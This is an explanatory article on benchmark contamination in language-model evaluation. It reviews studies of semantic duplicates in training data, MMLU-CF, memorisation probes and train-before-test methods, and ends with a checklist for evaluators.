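*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even after exact copies of test questions are removed from the training data, paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can still lead a model to the answer.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common semantic duplicates of test questions are in Olmo 3's training data. A training example is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test question, they retrieved the texts with the most similar embeddings and had Gemini judge whether each was a semantic duplicate.

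They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Standard clean-up methods, all used together, removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The definition is broad, which partly explains the 100% for MBPP. One MBPP problem is to flatten a nested list, and ordinary code that does this, such as an example from a programming course, counts as a duplicate. The figures also don't apply to MMLU, BBH or TyDi QA, which the researchers didn't search for.

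In a second experiment, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When rewritten questions made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the rate in real data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

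An equal gain on seen and unseen questions looks more like the result of practising the task than of memorising answers. The researchers argue that similarity of topic alone doesn't explain the gain, because training on the texts closest to MuSR in the corpus barely helped. But they had found no MuSR-like problems in that corpus, so this control included hardly any practice on the task. For the same reason, they did not observe the realistic rate of 4 in 10,000 for MuSR itself.

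Exact copies, by contrast, raised MBPP scores by 17 points on the seen half and 9 on the unseen half, so about 8 points came from having seen those particular questions. On ZebraLogic, the gains were 11.5 and 6.5 points, a difference of 5 points (own calculations).

### Testing the model's memory

When the training data are private, an evaluator can hide an option in an MMLU question and ask the model to fill it in. The hidden option should be wrong, because a model can work out the right answer. In the question about the list from 25 to 100, a model could guess the wrong option 75, but nothing suggests 22, another wrong option. If a model supplies the hidden option for many questions where it is as arbitrary as 22, that is strong evidence that the model has seen those questions.

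*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some models, given only an MMLU question, reproduced its answer options exactly. This shows that the text was in their training data, but not how much it raised their scores. The models may have seen the text on the original quiz site rather than in MMLU, and a model that can't reproduce the options may still remember the right answer.

Another approach is to write a new test. MMLU-CF has 10,000 private test questions and 10,000 public validation questions, taken from 2.7 million questions on the web. The researchers rephrased each question and shuffled its options. In about half of the questions, they also replaced one option with "None of the other choices", which became the right answer if it replaced the correct option.

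GPT-4o scored 88.0 on MMLU and 73.4 on MMLU-CF. That 14.6-point drop doesn't measure contamination, because the researchers chose harder questions and the new option, "None of the other choices", makes them harder still. All five commercial models lost between 13 and 16 points. Differences between models are more informative. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B were almost level on MMLU, at 82.0 and 82.3, but scored 68.9 and 63.7 on MMLU-CF. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could a difference in how well the models handle the new option.

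The public half may help to detect future leaks. So far, models score about the same on both halves. With 10,000 questions in each half and scores near 70%, a gap of more than about 1.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance (own calculation). If a new model scored higher on the public half by more than that, it probably trained on those questions.

### Right answers to faulty questions

MMLU's faulty questions can also help detect memorisation. A model that is good at a subject should not choose the answer in a wrong key, so choosing it suggests that the model has memorised the key. In the seven subjects with the most errors, Gema and colleagues compared leading models' scores on faulty and sound questions. Most scores were lower on the faulty ones, but in professional law and formal logic some were similar or even higher, which the researchers suggest may be evidence of memorisation.

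A high score on the faulty questions is weak evidence that a model has trained on the test, because "faulty" doesn't always mean that the key is wrong. Most of the faulty law questions have several correct options, including the one in the key, so a knowledgeable model can easily get the point. With only 18 such questions in the sample, a score near 70% also has a standard error of about 11 percentage points (own calculation). Even when the key is wrong, a model may agree with it because the source website contains the same mistake or because the wrong answer is a common misconception.

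A stricter test would look only at the model's mistakes on questions where the answer key is wrong. Each of these questions has three wrong options, one of which the key lists as correct. A model that makes mistakes at random would choose that option in about a third of its mistakes. A much higher share would suggest memorisation, unless that option is also the most tempting.

### Giving every model the same practice

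Task practice doesn't put test questions in the training data, so the searches above can't detect it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose evening it out by giving every model the same practice before the test.

They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, split into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that time, developers began to report including instruction data in pretraining, or choosing data mixtures by their effect on benchmarks. They estimated the gap in scores between newer and older models pretrained with the same amount of compute. They then trained all the models for three epochs on MMLU's auxiliary set, or on mathematics problems for GSM8K, and estimated the gap again.

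| Test | Gap as released | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, 36 instruction-tuned and chat models | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Newer models, as released, scored higher than older ones on every test. Giving all the models the same preparation for the tests removed almost all of that lead on MMLU and GSM8K. It also changed the MMLU ranking: models moved by 4.8 places on average, and one moved by 16.

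The newer models had mainly become better at multiple choice, and memorised questions can't easily explain their original lead over older models. On ARC-Challenge, the two groups did equally well in cloze format (without visible options), but the newer models led by 12 points when the same questions had lettered options. On MMLU, the gap shrank to 0.8 points in cloze format.

Larger models still scored higher after the extra training, so it didn't simply make all the models equal, although it could in principle hide real differences between them. The researchers also gave some of the older models this training, which raised their MMLU scores by 8.6 points compared with the others. Giving all the models a further round reduced this lead to 0.6 points.

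The result for BBH is less clear. The remaining gap of 1.5 points is no longer statistically significant, but there may still be a real difference. The general multiple-choice questions used to train the models also have little in common with BBH tasks such as tracking shuffled objects.

A gain on MMLU after instruction tuning may come from practice with lettered options. FLAN V2, a collection of existing language datasets rewritten as instructions, raised the 13B LLaMA model's 5-shot score by 4.8 points. Such data contain many multiple-choice questions, so the gain alone doesn't show that the model learned any facts. The base model may also have had practice during pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, much as LESS selects instruction data.

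Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend giving every model equal practice before testing as a default part of benchmarking, but this requires suitable practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, object that MMLU's auxiliary training set consists largely of reading comprehension. In their experiment, a model's score on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on the practice data.

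Their alternative needs only one solved example, from which the model learns the format by reinforcement learning. The model then answers each test question several times, and the training rewards answers that agree with the majority, without using the answer key. In published results, tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. After this procedure the gap almost vanished, though a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

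Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. That may be too strong, because reinforcement learning can also improve reasoning. The procedure may have taught the base model reasoning skills that the tuned versions had already learned.

### What an evaluator can check

When the training data are public, most of the work is searching and scoring again.

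1. Look up the source datasets and their splits. For TyDi QA, make sure that the "validation" file is not among them.
2. Search for every test question, and report the share of questions with a match for each benchmark. Then search by meaning and read the closest matches. Comparing 1,350 selected examples with all of MMLU takes about 19 million comparisons (own calculation), which is little work with embeddings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines both kinds of search with a judgement of whether the tasks overlap. For TyDi QA, the embedding model has to work across languages.
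3. Score the saved outputs again without the matched questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) does this for every question that shares 13 consecutive words with the training data. In one corpus this removed 161 of 36,934 questions, and the lead of its data filter over random selection went from 3.11 to 3.16 points. Copied text therefore didn't explain that lead, though paraphrases still could.
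4. If the instruction data contain matches, replace them with the next examples in the ranking and train again. With 13,500 examples or fewer, this is usually affordable.

In research on data selection, the pretraining data are often private but the instruction data are public, so these checks can still cover the instruction data, which are what differ between the models. If the instruction data are private too, the evaluator can only test the models.

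1. Hide wrong options in a few hundred MMLU questions. Do the same with newly written questions to see how often a model guesses an option by chance.
2. Measure the gain on new questions as well. A short program can generate them for BBH's algorithmic tasks, and speakers of the TyDi QA languages can write some about recent Wikipedia articles. A gain that appears only on the official questions suggests contamination, provided that the new set is large enough to detect it.
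3. Run MMLU in cloze format too. If the gain disappears, the model probably got better at choosing letters.
4. Give the base model and all tuned models the same practice, with MMLU's auxiliary set, TyDi QA's training split or newly generated BBH questions. Start with about 1,000 examples and add more until the base model's score levels off. The full auxiliary set is seven times as large as the data that LESS selects, so training on all of it could erase what the models learned from the selection.
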